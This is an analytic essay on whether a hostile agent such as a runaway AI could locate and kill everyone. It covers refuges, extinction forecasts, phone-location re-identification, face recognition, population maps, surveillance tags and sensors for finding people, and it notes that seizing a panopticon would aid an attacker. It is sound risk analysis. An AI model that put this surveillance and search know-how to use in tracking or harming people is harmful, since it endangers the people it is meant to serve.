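# Could a hostile agent find every person on Earth, and how much can bunkers and dispersal protect?

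## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study human extinction disagree about whether a powerful enemy could kill everyone. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, judged that hostile forces on the scale of an alien invasion or a runaway artificial intelligence "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, started from the opposite hypothesis, that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to kill them all (Vermeer, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Scientific American, 2025).

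Neither position is as firm as it sounds. Beckstead gives hostile forces a couple of sentences in a paper mostly about other catastrophes, and Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Each claim is also difficult to test as a whole because it combines several quite different tasks.

### Locating, reaching, outlasting

An attacker that wants to kill everyone has to locate people, reach them with something lethal, and outlast anyone it did not reach, so that they die in hiding or come out while the danger is still there. If any of these steps fails, some people survive.

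Secrecy can make a shelter hard to locate. During the Cold War, the United States government built a bunker for members of Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia, and kept it secret until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. An enemy who did not know about the bunker would have had no particular reason to target the hotel. Beckstead, who describes this case, adds that there may be other bunkers that are still not publicly known.

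An attacker can locate people and still fail to reach them. Survival International, an advocacy organisation, counts more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, and an attacker could learn roughly where many of them live. But a disease that passes from person to person needs a chain of contact, and these groups have very little contact with anyone else. Beckstead judges that infecting them would take some special effort, even with an engineered pandemic.

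Whether people in hiding can outlast an attack depends on how long their supplies last and how long the attacker can keep going. A US nuclear submarine carries a crew of over 100 and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. The crew would survive if the danger on the surface faded within two months, but if it lasted 200 days they would run out of food, even if the attacker never found the boat. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that a machine in lasting control would not need to act quickly.

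A little arithmetic shows how the links combine. Suppose the world holds N people. The attacker locates a share L of them and kills a share R of those it has located, and a share S of everyone it missed is still alive at the end. Then

survivors = N × (1 − L × R) × S.

An attacker who can locate and reach almost everyone still has nearly all of the difficult work left. If N is 8 billion and L and R are both 99.9 per cent, the attacker misses about 16 million people. To get the number of survivors below 5,000 (a threshold explained later), S has to fall to about 0.0003, which means that all but three in every ten thousand of the people in hiding must die.

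An agent could try to avoid locating people by using something that spreads everywhere, but this would leave survivors. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen with a lethality of 99.99 per cent would leave more than 800,000 people alive, even if everybody caught it. To kill them too, the agent would have to find them, and the chain would start again with a smaller and better hidden population.

### Hazards that do not look for anyone

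Indifferent hazards, such as fallout, disease and famine, do not look for survivors. A hostile agent is a state, group or machine that intends harm and can change its plan in response to what people do. Either can be a global-reach hazard, meaning that its effects can extend to every inhabited region, as the dust from a very large asteroid impact might.

The difference matters most for bunkers. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal ones, with four and a half months of food and basic fuel in stock, and a 1978 law requires owners of residential buildings to include a fallout shelter or pay a fee. This is sensible against fallout. Radioactivity decays at the same rate whether or not people take shelter, so those inside only have to wait. Everyone can safely know where the shelters are, which helps people reach them quickly.

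A hostile agent outside the shelter could use the building law as a rough guide to where people went, and the published size of the food stock as a rough guide to how long they can stay. Strong walls would hardly matter, because the agent could wait by the exit or return in the fifth month. A shelter designed against an indifferent hazard relies on the danger weakening by itself, and a hostile agent can choose to keep that from happening.

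This distinction differs from the one between natural and human-made dangers. People start a nuclear war, and they can choose targets and change their minds until the last launch, but the wind then determines where the fallout goes. A single attack can also switch back and forth between the two kinds. Vermeer's team thought that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, because the initial attack would not be enough.

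### Words for searching and for hiding

Detection means noticing that a person is present, location means determining where they are, and identification means establishing who they are. A thermal camera can detect a person in a forest, and with map coordinates it can also locate them, but it may never identify them. An attacker who wants to kill everyone doesn't need names as such, but names can help measure completeness, the share of all living people that a search has found. A searcher who has found 7.9 billion people can't tell whether anyone is left without an independent estimate of the total population, and a register of names is one way to get that estimate.

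Sweep width is the effective width of the strip in which a moving sensor detects its target. A sensor with a sweep width of 100 metres covers one square kilometre for every 10 kilometres it travels. The width is called "effective" because real sensors miss some targets. A sensor that detects half of the people in a strip 200 metres wide also has a sweep width of 100 metres.

A correlated miss is a failure to detect that repeats because its cause stays the same. Suppose each pass of a search finds nine people in ten. If the misses happen purely by chance, three passes leave one person in a thousand undetected. But if the tenth person was missed because of the rock overhead, the rock will still be there on later passes, and the searcher will keep missing one person in ten for as long as the search uses the same sensor.

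A "bunker" or "shelter" is a structure that protects the people inside from a hazard for a limited time. The two words mean nearly the same thing, though Beckstead notes that "bunker" tends to be associated with large government projects. A "refuge" is meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and to help with recovery afterwards. A submarine on patrol is not a refuge by this definition because it isn't meant for that purpose, though it might happen to serve as one.

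Engineers rate a fallout shelter by its protection factor, the radiation dose outdoors divided by the dose inside. With a factor of 100, a person indoors receives one hundredth of the outdoor dose. The factor does not account for food, air or enemies. The corresponding term for endurance is surface independence, a refuge's ability to sustain itself without any exchange with the Earth's surface. The submarine can do this for about three months.

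A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several supposedly separate refuges at once. Ten bunkers with the same faulty air filter, for example, could all fail for the same reason. Adding bunkers improves safety only if they do not all fail together. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, therefore borrows a principle from safety engineering, where designers want each barrier to be enough by itself, independent of the others, and as different from them as possible.

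### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Arguments about survival often go wrong because one person is talking about billions of deaths and another about the death of everyone. There is also a third outcome between these two.

A population can survive the death of most of its members. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, yet that population has descendants alive today. Some scholars set the lower limit for a "global catastrophe" at 10 million deaths, and others at a tenth of the world's population.

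Collapse concerns what happens to a society, regardless of how many people die. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, defines it as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. He explains that a productive society depends on many specialised systems, such as electricity, water, food and transport, and a long failure in any one of them can bring down the rest. People also behave differently when they expect the future to be short. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one if his life is at stake, others then expect to get away with theft, and still others stop investing in anything a thief could take. Whether a collapse would then lead to human extinction is a separate question, which Rodriguez addresses in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*

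Extinction requires much more. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes it as eliminating virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit, with any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and calls this "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

Forecasters need a numerical definition of extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants, defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In a world of 8 billion people, 5,000 is about one person in 1.6 million.

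The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors is a convention with no particular basis in biology. Hanson takes 100 survivors as his reference point because groups of about seventy seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas, and he guesses that such a remnant could return to present levels of population and productivity within 20,000 years. Vermeer speaks of a few thousand. Hanson also mentions estimates that put the minimum for a functioning sexual species at about ten thousand. He adds that his hundred survivors must live fairly close to one another, a condition that a headcount does not measure. The tournament's rule would therefore count 4,000 people in one well-stocked valley as extinct, though they might do quite well, and 6,000 people in isolated bands of a dozen as survivors, though they might die out within a few generations. The threshold is still useful, mainly because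 any ordinary catastrophe would leave so many more survivors that small errors in it hardly matter.

The forecasts show how wide the gap is. They are median probabilities from the tournament's superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range prediction), which Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published together. The last column is calculated by division.

| Source of danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
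| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Non-anthropogenic dangers, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |

The forecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, yet they rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, suggests that AI poses the greater extinction risk "maybe because it can deliberately hunt down survivors". On that reading, the gap reflects the difference between a hostile agent and an indifferent hazard. This can't fully explain the forecasts, since asteroids don't hunt survivors and still have the second-lowest ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk, presumably because forecasters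 had in mind asteroids big enough to ruin the whole planet. The ratios are also not proper conditional probabilities, because they divide one median by another. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, and the main forecasts stopped in October 2022, so the AI figures in particular are old.

Jebari uses another idea from engineering, the safety factor, to explain why 8 billion people should be so hard to reduce to 5,000. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, a cautious engineer limits it to 50, or even 10, to allow for mistakes that nobody foresaw. The size of the human population and its spread over most of the planet's land provide a similar margin. But Hanson's model suggests that numbers protect a species only to the extent that its members are exposed differently. If individuals differ little in how well they resist a disaster, an event slightly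 stronger than one that kills most people kills everyone, however many there were to start with.

### Where the idea of refuges comes from

During the Cold War many governments built shelters for officials and key military personnel, and some, above all Switzerland, built them for the general population, but Jebari points out that preventing extinction was never their explicit purpose. Hanson proposed refuges for that purpose. If a disaster left the number of survivors close to the threshold for recovery, he argued, a few "special sanctuaries" might make the difference. He suggested stocking them with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a hundred people cannot run an industrial society. In the same year Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote, permanently occupied refuge anywhere on Earth, and thought that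 building one might be more cost-effective than building refuges in space. Jebari estimated that a Moon colony of 80 people would cost roughly 700 billion dollars before running costs, and proposed isolated, self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground refuges instead. Permanent occupation was a correction to Hanson's plan, in which people would enter the sanctuaries only when trouble came, and one of them might already carry a slow infection. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, asked what design such a refuge would need to succeed. Beckstead, writing in the same volume of the journal *Futures*, was doubtful because existing shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection, although nobody planned them for that purpose.

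## What phones, records and cameras reveal about where people are

An attacker trying to locate billions of people would probably begin with existing data. Most adults carry a phone that regularly reveals its approximate location, and governments and companies keep registers, photographs and maps of homes. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 84 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and that 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Whether phone data could locate nearly everyone depends on how reliably a phone's location matches its owner's, and on who has no phone.

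### How a phone's position becomes known

A phone has to register with a mobile network to receive calls, and while it is on, it exchanges signals with nearby antennas so that the operator can route calls to it. When the owner makes a call or sends a message, the operator also stores a record. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used records that each held a user number, the hour and an antenna number. Operators know where their antennas are, so a record like this places the phone within an area of about one square kilometre. The area can be much larger in open country, where antennas are farther apart.

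Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own orbits, and a phone works out its position from the tiny differences in when the signals arrive. The satellites receive nothing from the phone, so the position stays inside it until a program sends it on. Under an open sky the position is accurate to a few metres. Indoors the signals are weak, and a few metres of rock block them completely.

Wi-Fi fills part of that gap. A phone picks up the identifying numbers of nearby routers, and several companies keep databases of where those routers are. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, a study of students, found that the positions of only 20 routers were enough to locate a student 90 per cent of the time, although the typical student's phone had picked up about 22,000. For some students four routers were enough, because people spend most of their time in very few places.

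Apps can share a phone's location with other companies. A weather app with permission to use the location, for example, can send the coordinates to an advertising company along with an advertising identifier, a number that stays the same across apps until the owner resets it. Two companies can then use that number to match their records. *The tradeoff between the utility and risk of location data* (2019) compares app location data with the call records that telecom companies have kept for much longer, and rates the privacy risk of the app data as higher. One reason is that an app can log a phone's location even on a day when the phone makes no calls.

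All of these methods locate a device rather than a person. Someone who leaves her phone at home will appear to be there when she is out, and in a poor household six people may share one phone.

### Linking a trace to a person

Record linkage means working out which entries in separate files concern the same person. This is simple if both files contain the same phone number, but entries can also be matched by place and time. Suppose a file of unnamed phone traces includes a phone that is on a certain street at night and at a certain school during working hours. If only one teacher at the school lives on that street, the trace is very probably hers, and it also shows where else she has been. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* explains that a person's two most visited places are likely to be home and work, and the third is often a school or a shopping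 centre.

*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists several cases in which people were identified in real datasets. Researchers re-identified users in a Netflix film-rating dataset by comparing it with the public film site IMDb. Press photographs of celebrities beside numbered New York taxis made it possible to follow their journeys in a file of taxi trips.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of how distinctive a person's location trace is. It used fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, accurate to the hour and the nearest antenna. For 95 per cent of them, an outsider who knew four points (each a place and a time) could pick out their trace as the only match in the file. Researchers call this share the file's "unicity".

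Later tests on other data gave similar or stronger results. The table shows what share of people a given number of points singles out.

| Data | Two points | Three points | Four points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de Montjoye and colleagues: 1.5 million people, 15 months | not given | not given | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues: 1 million people, 3 months | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues: model of 60 million people | not given | not given | 93% |
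| Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*: 100,000 people, 75 days | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Mishra and colleagues used a public dataset with the city and dates hidden. They recovered both, and the city was Nagoya, Japan. Two points worked so well there partly because the dataset is small and records place and time in finer units than the call records do.

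The main objection to the 2013 result was that it might not hold for larger populations. A trace that is unique among a million people might match many others among twenty million, and one critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a file of that size. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on data where they could check the answer. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of a million people, but the measured figure was about 70 per cent. The method underestimates because it assumes that every trace is either unique or an exact copy of one other trace, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

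For files larger than their own, they offered a model and also a floor. Unicity falls as the number of people N grows, but it falls more and more slowly. A straight line that continues the slope measured at a size N₀ must therefore stay below the true curve:

U(N) ≥ U(N₀) + (N − N₀) × U′(N₀).

With four points and N₀ at one million, this floor is 73 per cent at 20 million people and 22 per cent at 60 million. If the line continues, it reaches zero a little before 80 million, so it gives no useful bound for a file of the whole world. This matters less because people in different countries, such as Peru and Poland, use different antennas, so a world file would mostly be a collection of national files. But most people live in the twenty or so countries with more than 80 million inhabitants, and for those countries the only estimate comes from the model.

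To identify the person behind a unique trace, someone still has to obtain the four points and get them right. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a trial of seven re-identification algorithms in which the best attached the correct identity to only 20 per cent of traces. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a figure of up to 35 per cent for an attacker who already has people's home and work addresses. The same review misreads the 95 per cent from 2013 as the accuracy with which one can de-identify users. De Montjoye and colleagues measured how many people four correct points would single out.

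The share of people who can be singled out by their locations also depends heavily on how finely the map is divided. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites an analysis of United States census data in which the combination of home and work locations singled out 5 per cent of people. In Nagoya, the same combination singled out 68 per cent, and adding one more regular destination raised this to 91 per cent.

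Linking records from different sources would help an attacker mainly to measure how much of the population it had covered. It shows when two phones belong to one person, and it can identify registered people who have left no other trace.

### Cameras and faces

A camera can locate someone who left their phone at home. Face-recognition software finds a face in the picture and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template, which is similar for different pictures of the same person. The software compares this template with a gallery of stored ones and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold, giving the operator a name, a place and a time. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more people who are in the gallery.

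In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live face recognition for the police. At a typical setting, the system picked out about 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list, it also wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 passers-by who weren't on it, or one false match in 60 million comparisons. An attacker who wanted to identify any passer-by would need a gallery of all 8 billion people, which at the same rate would produce about 130 false matches for each person who walked past. The attacker could raise the match threshold, but the system would then miss more people. Searching only the faces of people whose phones or addresses put them nearby would also reduce false matches, but it would make the cameras dependent on those other records.

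Face recognition software can't name a person whose photograph isn't on file, but the camera still shows that somebody is there. Coverage is a harder limit, because cameras are mostly in streets, shops and stations, and large parts of the inhabited world have none. Some misses are also correlated. If a person always covers her face, the hundredth camera will fail to identify her for the same reason the first did.

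### Maps of where people ought to be

A census counts people by district, and a rural district can be very large. Gridded population maps divide each district into square cells, commonly 100 metres or one kilometre wide, and spread its total over them. The simplest grids spread it by area. Others, such as WorldPop from the University of Southampton, put more people where satellite images show buildings or lights at night. The maps estimate how many people live in each cell in a reference year, without observing anyone there.

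Checking such a map in the countryside requires a headcount that doesn't come from the census. For *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) used resettlement counts from dam projects, because authorities usually survey a valley's inhabitants before they flood it. They compared the number of people dam authorities reported resettling from 307 reservoir areas in 35 countries with the populations that five global grids showed there. All five grids were too low, by amounts ranging from 53 per cent for WorldPop to 84 per cent for GHS-POP, a European Commission grid. An earlier test had found that the building data behind GHS-POP picked up only about 4 per cent of rural buildings.

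These figures may overstate the error in today's maps. WorldPop's error fell from about 80 per cent for 2000 to 32 per cent for 2010, and the comparison has no data after that. Two thirds of the reservoirs are in China, but leaving out the Chinese ones hardly changed the result.

The people who make the grids reject the wider conclusion. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues published a reply to the paper, and WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* attributes the finding to a flawed research design and a misreading of local anomalies. They argue that a low count in a flooded valley can mean that the grid places the valley's people in the wrong cells, even though the national total is about right. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* gives this some support. It tested the method on a simulated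 population in Namibia and found little sign that old or inaccurate census figures were a major cause of errors in individual cells.

A family is equally hard to find with the map whether the map places it in the wrong cell or no census ever counted it. But only an uncounted family makes the population total too low, and an attacker would use that total to check its search.

Census totals can also be wrong. Tatem and Espey (2025), in *Global population data is in crisis*, report that South Africa's 2022 census probably missed more than 30 per cent of the population, and that Paraguay's latest census found a fifth fewer people than expected. Tatem also co-wrote the reply, so critics of the grids are not the only ones with this concern about censuses. An error of 1 per cent in the world total would be about 80 million people. The forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction was 5,000 people,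 so an attacker could never use a census to confirm that it had reached that threshold.

### Who is missing from the records

ITU counts 2 billion people who do not use the internet, about 24 per cent of the world. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Phone ownership is a better guide than internet use to who can be traced, because even a basic phone that only makes calls leaves call records. Sixteen per cent of people aged ten or over have no phone, or roughly 1.1 billion people if the age group numbers about 7 billion. In low-income countries the share is 43 per cent. These figures leave out younger children, but nearly all of them live with someone older, and a single phone in a house can reveal where the whole family sleeps.

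People without identity records are missing from the lists against which an attacker could check its count, though this doesn't hide them from cameras or phone networks. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021* estimated that just under 850 million people had no official proof of identity. About half were children, and the vast majority lived in lower-income countries in Africa and South Asia. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce, cites a newer World Bank estimate of more than 800 million. The 2021 dataset also estimated that at least 1.1 billion people had no digital record of their identity.

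A much smaller number of people are missing from nearly every source of data. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) identifies at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, according to the Associated Press article *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025). EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025) notes that their total population is uncertain. An opinion piece by Cusurichi Palacios and Marubo, *Brazil and Peru are failing uncontacted people*, says half of the groups together number tens of thousands of people. That is roughly one person in 100,000, but still several times the tournament's threshold.

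It would be wrong to add these groups together. A girl in a remote village may be offline, have no birth certificate and live in a cell that the grid shows as empty, and a sum would count her three times. The number of people in at least one of two groups is

|A or B| = |A| + |B| − |A and B|,

and the published totals do not include the last term. With 2 billion people offline and 800 million without identification, the number in at least one group could be anything from 2 billion to 2.8 billion.

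For an attacker who combines several methods, the people whom every method misses matter more, and their number is less certain. Anywhere from nobody to 800 million people could both lack identification and be offline. If the two gaps were unrelated, about 24 per cent of the people without identification would also be offline, or roughly 190 million. The real overlap is probably larger, because both gaps are widest in poor countries. The misses are correlated because poverty and remoteness keep the same people out of many kinds of records.

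The rural shortfall can't be included in such a sum. It is a percentage for 307 flooded areas, which Láng-Ritter and colleagues say are not a statistically representative sample. They also used versions of three of the grids, including WorldPop, that match United Nations totals for each country, so a person missing from one cell may be counted in another.

### Making everyone wear a tracker

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" with almost none of these gaps. He was asking what could protect civilisation if a discovery made it easy for one person to destroy a city. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would upload its recordings continuously, and software would classify what the wearer was doing. If something looked suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would check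 the feed and could send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers could take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. In the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one reader took the passage as an extreme hypothetical and worried that others would report it as a policy proposal.

Bostrom wrote that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost around 140 dollars per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, this comes to about 1.1 trillion dollars. That was slightly more than 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and less than 1 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries. His percentage is therefore roughly right, but the 140 dollars is an assumption about where falling prices might lead. He did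 not calculate it from the cost of tags, networks and staff.

The networks alone would be a serious obstacle. If each tag streamed video at one megabit per second, it would send about 320 gigabytes a month. According to ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones, so each tag would send about 16 times the high-income average and more than 90 times the low-income one. Tags for people who have no subscription would add still more traffic. Tags that analysed the video themselves and sent only alerts and positions would need far less data, but the officers would have less information to check.

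The panopticon also relies on people keeping their tags on. If a few people take theirs off, the tags stop transmitting and the police know where to start looking. If a hundred million people did so, the police would have far more cases than they could follow up, and a person who never received a tag would not trigger an alert at all. In Bostrom's scenario most people have a reason to cooperate, because the system protects them from mass murder, but they would lose that reason as soon as they realised that a murderer was running it.

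A hostile agent would do better to seize a working panopticon than to build one. The agent would start with a nearly complete list of where everyone was that morning, and people would take off their tags only after they learned of the first deaths. Bostrom warns that such surveillance could help despotic governments. For someone worried about extinction, the risk that a hostile agent could seize the system counts against building it, even with good intentions.

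### When the power fails

Phone tracking requires power for both the phone and the mast. Many masts have batteries that last for hours, and some have generators that run for as long as someone refuels them. A phone's battery lasts a day or two on a charge. Navigation satellites would keep broadcasting for some time after a collapse on the ground, so a phone with a solar charger could still show its owner where she was. Without a network, however, it could not send her location to anyone else.

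An attacker that brings down the power grid to starve people therefore also stops getting new location data. Keeping the grid running to track people means that water pumps, cold stores and hospitals can keep running too. The attacker could try to power only the phone masts and its own computers, but people would still need somewhere to charge their phones.

Old records would survive wherever the attacker had copies and the power to read them, and at first they would be quite useful. In the call records that Farzanehfar and colleagues studied, a person's ten most visited places accounted on average for more than 85 per cent of their recorded activity. How quickly the records went out of date would depend on what people did next. When Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan in October 2019, Mishra and colleagues found that activity in Nagoya's main residential areas fell to its lowest level in the 75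 days they studied. If this means that people stayed at home, the storm made them easier to locate. An evacuation would have the opposite effect, as would a famine that drove people out of the cities to look for food. After a few weeks of that, the attacker would have a list of mostly empty houses, and it would need sensors that can detect people without devices to find those who had left.

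## Detecting a person who carries no device

A person who carries no device still gives off heat, breath, sound and traces of DNA, and reflects light and radio waves. An attacker whose phone records were out of date would have to rely on these signs. Most of them fade within metres or are blocked by ordinary barriers such as a roof, and sensors that find nearly everyone in a controlled test often do much worse in the field.

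### What a body gives off

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Some of it leaves as infrared radiation with a wavelength of around 10 micrometres, about twenty times that of visible light. Thermal cameras record this radiation, and in open country on a cold night a camera with a long lens can pick out a person several kilometres away. The picture only shows differences in temperature, though, so the person has to be warmer or colder than the ground behind her. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*, point out that stony ground on a hot summer day often reaches body temperature or exceeds it. (SAR stands for search and rescue.)

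A person also breathes out about one kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. In a closed room of 30 cubic metres, this raises the concentration by roughly 770 parts per million every hour. Outdoor air contains about 430 parts per million, so a cheap sensor in the room would detect the change within minutes. Outdoors, a breeze of two metres per second carries 200 cubic metres of air every second through an area ten metres wide and ten metres high. One person adds about 12 milligrams of carbon dioxide to that air, which raises the concentration by 0.03 parts per million. That is far less than the tens of parts per million by which plants alone can shift it between day and night.

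The table gives rough ranges for good sensors in favourable conditions.

| Sign | How far away a sensor can pick it up | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | several kilometres in the open | roofs, leaves, rock, ground as warm as the body |
| Carbon dioxide | the same room, or the outlet of its air duct | wind |
| Movement and radar reflection | several kilometres in the open, metres through a wall | hills, metal, thick wet earth |
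| Sound | tens of metres for footsteps, hundreds for a shout | wind, walls, other noise |
| DNA | a room for air, perhaps kilometres downstream for water | dilution and decay |
| The heart's magnetic field | about 10 centimetres | distance alone |

The heart's magnetic field made news in 2026, after American forces rescued an airman who had hidden for two days in a mountain crevice in southern Iran. The New York Post reported that the CIA had located him with Ghost Murmur, a secret device that supposedly picks up heartbeats by their magnetism. President Trump hinted at a range of 40 miles, according to Fast Company's *That 'quantum heartbeat detector' allegedly used to find the lost US pilot?*

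Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?* quotes physicists who did not believe the story. John Wikswo, who has measured the heart's magnetic field since the 1970s, said that it is barely detectable at the surface of the chest, about 10 centimetres from the source, and a thousand times weaker at one metre. The field falls with the cube of the distance, so at 40 miles it would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ times weaker than at the chest, and the heartbeats of any nearby sheep and dogs would add noise. The airman also switched on a survival beacon that guided the rescuers to him, so he is a poor example of someone who carried no device.

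Magnetic sensors are improving, however. PRISMA++'s *Diamond magnetometers can open a new window into heart activity* (2026) describes diamond sensors that measured the heart's magnetic field at room temperature, whereas older instruments often needed extreme cold. The diamond sensors are meant for medical diagnosis, in which a patient can lie right beside the sensor.

### Seeing people from orbit

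A satellite can pass over every country without permission, but it is hundreds of kilometres away, and at that distance physics limits the detail a telescope can record.

The limit comes from the way light waves spread when they pass through an opening, which for a telescope is the width of its mirror. Suppose light reaches an opening of width D at a small angle θ. The waves at one edge then travel farther than the waves at the other edge by D × θ. If this extra distance is exactly one wavelength, every wave from one half of the opening meets a wave from the other half that is out of step with it, and the two cancel. The blurred spot from a single point of light therefore ends at an angle of one wavelength divided by D. This holds for a slit, and for a round mirror the same calculation gives 1.22 times as much. Two points on the ground that are closer together than this angle merge into one,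 so the smallest detail a satellite can separate is

resolution = 1.22 × wavelength × height / aperture.

A satellite 500 kilometres up needs a mirror about 0.6 metres wide to see half-metre detail in visible light. To see the same detail in thermal infrared, where the wavelength is twenty times longer, it needs a mirror about 12 metres wide. The largest telescope in space, the James Webb Space Telescope, has a 6.5-metre mirror. A satellite at 250 kilometres would need a mirror only half as wide, but air drag at that height would pull it out of orbit unless it kept firing its engine.

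A telescope can detect objects too small for it to resolve, such as stars. From 500 kilometres away, a mirror the size of the Hubble telescope's (2.4 metres) can resolve details about 2.5 metres across in thermal infrared. A person lying down covers roughly a tenth of a square that size. If her clothes are 10 degrees warmer than the ground, the whole square looks about one degree warmer, and good detectors can measure much smaller differences. But adjacent stones, bushes and bare soil also differ by a few degrees, so an enormous number of other squares would look just as warm.

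The sharpest commercial satellites take visible-light pictures in which each pixel is about 30 centimetres across on the ground. Their operators can photograph a chosen place several times a day, but they cover only a small part of the world's land each day. Planet, an American company, photographs nearly all the world's land about once a day, at around three metres per pixel. A person fills a small fraction of a pixel that size, and even at half a metre per pixel, someone standing fills only about one pixel.

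Drone tests suggest that software needs pixels no more than a few centimetres wide to detect people reliably. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on aerial photographs of people on Učka, a mountain in Croatia. The detector found at least 95 per cent of them where a pixel covered less than 2.5 centimetres of ground, 62 per cent at just under 6 centimetres, and 14 per cent at just over 6. The last drop is so sudden that it may partly reflect a small sample. Even so, the best commercial satellite images have pixels about five times as wide as those at which the detector found only 14 per cent of people.

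Imaging all the land outside Antarctica once, an area of 135 million square kilometres, would produce 5.4 × 10¹⁴ half-metre pixels, or 540 terabytes at one byte per pixel. To repeat this every day, an attacker would have to process about six billion pixels a second, which a large data centre could manage. False alarms would be a bigger problem. A detector that wrongly flagged one pixel in a billion would still raise 540,000 false alarms each time, and nobody has a detector anywhere near that accurate for targets one pixel wide.

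Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any moment, and somewhat more than half of the land. Radar satellites send out their own radio waves, which pass through cloud and work at night, and some commercial ones reach a resolution of about 25 centimetres. But a person reflects radar only about as strongly as a metal ball a metre wide, so they are hard to tell from boulders and bushes. A walking person is even harder to recognise, because the satellite builds its image over several seconds and the movement smears it.

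A searcher who misses someone under a cloud may find her the next day, but roofs and evergreen forests stay in place and cause correlated misses. Americans spend about nine tenths of their time indoors. A satellite that passes over every night would photograph the same roof each time, which would show the attacker only that there is a house. Chimney smoke or a freshly dug garden would suggest that someone lives there, but the attacker would have to get closer to be sure.

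### Drones over open ground and forest

A drone at 100 metres is 5,000 times closer than a satellite at 500 kilometres, so by the same formula, a lens two centimetres wide can resolve six-centimetre detail in thermal infrared. The camera's pixel count then becomes the limit. According to Büttner and colleagues, typical drone thermal cameras have 640 by 512 pixels, about a third of a megapixel. In the pictures they gathered from rescue services' flights and exercises, the average person was about ten pixels tall.

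Published success rates for detection software can be too high, because drones take many nearly identical pictures seconds apart, and some may be used to train the software while others are used to test it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured this effect on a public set of thermal pictures. Their small detector found 33 per cent of people when the test pictures came from the same recordings as the training pictures, and 12 per cent when they came from different recordings. A standard detector, YOLO11n, found 54.5 per cent on recordings not used in its training, with about one false alarm for every seven pictures.

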